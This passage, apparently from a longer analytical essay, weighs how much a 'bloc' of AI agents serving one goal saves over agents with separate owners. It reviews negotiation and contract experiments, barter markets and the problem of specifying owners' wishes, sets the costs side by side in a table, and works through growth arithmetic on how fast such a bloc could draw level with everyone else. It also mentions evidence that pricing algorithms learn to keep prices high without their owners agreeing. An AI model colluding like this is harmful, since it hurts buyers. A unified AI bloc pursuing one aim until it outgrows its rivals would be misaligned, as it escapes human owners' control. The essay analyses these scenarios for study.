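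Contracts in ordinary language worked less well than contracts in code. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with contracts in code, 61 per cent with no contract, and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret. The models were weaker than today's best, and some of the remaining failures came from bad play, so the experiment shows more about the value of enforcement than about how much conflict remains once agreements are enforced.

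Hadfield and Koh discuss another way to commit, in which agents read each other's source code. If an owner's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a rival does best to run the same program, even in a one-off deal where both would normally cheat. But Hadfield and Koh also stress that today's neural networks are opaque, so reading one may not reveal what it will do. Contracts also can't easily cover work that nobody observes. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) finds that a loss remains if either some actions or some private information stay hidden, even when the other is fully revealed.

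Easy negotiation is also not enough when many parties have to trade. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and assigned it another to want. With 12 traders and wants assigned at random, the chance that the owner of what you want also wants what you have is 1 in 11. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of barter attempts succeeded. An exchange with money and posted bids raised success to 100 per cent, so separate owners can solve this problem if someone sets up the exchange.

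A central planner helped the barterers only slightly, but this is weak evidence against a bloc. The exchange showed that everyone could get what they wanted, and a competent planner that knew all the wishes should have found the same solution.

Some agreements fail even with free negotiation and good institutions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that would all be better off if they automated less, and finds that an agreement to do so would collapse because each firm would gain by breaking it.

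AI may also create new conflict costs. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to flood employers with job applications and sellers to make their prices harder to compare. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from experiments and real markets that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Agents that share one goal have no reason to do any of this to each other.

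### Finding out what the owner wants

An agent that negotiates perfectly can still buy the wrong thing, because the buyer may be unable to describe everything they want. Shahidi and colleagues contrast buying a house, where dozens of features matter, with selling one, which mostly involves trading price against speed.

The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, accepts that AI agents could make transactions much cheaper, but argues that the bottleneck then becomes specifying what people want, monitoring what the agent does, and settling who is liable when it goes wrong. In her example, a household's agent buys electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating. The family may learn what it cares about only when it sees the result and objects. Kiesling concludes that AI moves Hayek's knowledge problem into the relationship between people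 and their agents.

A bloc avoids most of this if it has a precise goal, such as producing as much energy as possible, but not if it serves a human owner, who also discovers preferences along the way. Such a bloc has to understand only one owner, whereas a market with a thousand owners has to repeat the work for each of them. But if the bloc misunderstands its owner, all its agents pursue the wrong aim.

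### The costs side by side

In this table, "measured" marks a result from an experiment, "calculated" a result from a simplified model, and "argued" a claim without a figure.

| What a shared goal removes | What AI also removes for separate owners | What both still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking and the monitoring it requires (argued) | Nearly all of it within each firm, if the agents are loyal (argued) | Honest misjudgement: models with similar success rates had average confidence of 61 to 93 per cent (measured) |
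| Exaggeration: about 16 per cent of gains for one buyer and one seller (calculated) | Most of it: the strongest models lost about 1 per cent before delay in tests by Liang and Xu (measured) | Working out what a good is worth (argued) |
| Fights over known gains: up to 38 per cent lost in auctions by Erdogan and colleagues (measured) | Much of it under suitable rules: the same models lost 3 to 5 per cent when they saw only rankings (measured) | Finding the best trades among many (argued) |
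| Broken promises: 32 per cent in games by Wyse and colleagues (measured) | Part of the damage: enforced contracts raised joint scores from 77 to 89 per cent (measured) | Dealing with events that nobody foresaw (argued) |
| Markups: two monopolists in a chain earned a quarter less than a merged firm (calculated) | Some, through contracts with fixed fees (argued) | Finding the true cost of one more unit (argued) |
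| Secrecy between rivals (argued) | Some, through shared suppliers of AI (argued) | Scattered facts: groups scored 30 per cent, against 81 per cent for one agent with all the facts (measured) |
| Congestion from agents that compete for attention (argued) | Little, and AI may make it worse (argued) | Delay: about 20 steps to combine reports from a million units (calculated) |

These figures come from small experiments in different settings, so they can't be added up. The overall saving also depends on how much of the economy consists of deals between parties with few alternatives. If such deals produced a quarter of all gains from trade, and agents with separate owners lost 8 per cent of the gains from those deals, a bloc that avoided the loss would save about 2 per cent of all gains from trade. It would also have to spend resources on keeping its agents loyal to one goal.

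### What an advantage does over time

Suppose a bloc starts with 10 per cent of the world's resources, and a shared goal raises its output once, by 15 per cent, which would be a generous estimate on the evidence so far. The bloc then produces 11.5 units for every 90 the others produce, so its share of output rises to about 11.3 per cent and stays there.

A lasting lead in growth matters much more. The bloc starts with one ninth as much as everyone else combined, so it has to grow nine times as much as they do to draw level. If its growth rate is higher by d a year, this takes

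ln(9)/d years.

With a lead of 1 percentage point, the bloc draws level after about 220 years, and with a lead of 5 points, after about 44. A bloc that starts with 30 per cent needs about 85 years with the smaller lead and about 17 with the larger.

Even a modest disadvantage in discovery could eventually outweigh what the bloc saves on bargaining and contracts. If a million similar agents discover less than rival owners do, and the bloc therefore grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly, its rivals' faster growth cancels out its 15 per cent gain in 14 years.

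A one-off gain can turn into faster growth if the bloc reinvests it. Suppose every owner's machines produce a quarter of their value each year, and every owner spends 40 per cent of this output on new machines. If the machines don't wear out, every owner grows at 10 per cent a year. If unity lets the bloc produce 15 per cent more with the same machines, it grows at 11.5 per cent and, with this lead of 1.5 points, draws level with the other owners after about 146 years. Other owners can copy its rate of investment, as the strategy-stealing assumption requires, but not the productivity it gains from unity.

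This works only if new machines are as productive as the old ones. When each owner has a fixed amount of land, extra machines eventually add less. If doubling the machines raises output by only 41 per cent, reinvestment turns the 15 per cent gain into about 32 per cent, and the bloc's share settles at about 12.8 per cent.

The bloc draws level sooner when everyone grows faster, because under reinvestment its growth rate is 1.15 times the others'. It needs almost 500 years if the others grow at 3 per cent a year, but about 15 if they grow at 100 per cent. Hadfield and Koh note that if AI automates research, standard models imply explosive growth unless the returns to research fall steeply. Explosive growth would leave owners with different values less time to agree on a coalition against the bloc.

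However fast growth is, the others' economy has to double about 21 times before the bloc's is as large, and by then it is more than two million times its starting size. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries only about 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses now. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the world economy would reach that limit when the bloc's share was about 30 per cent.
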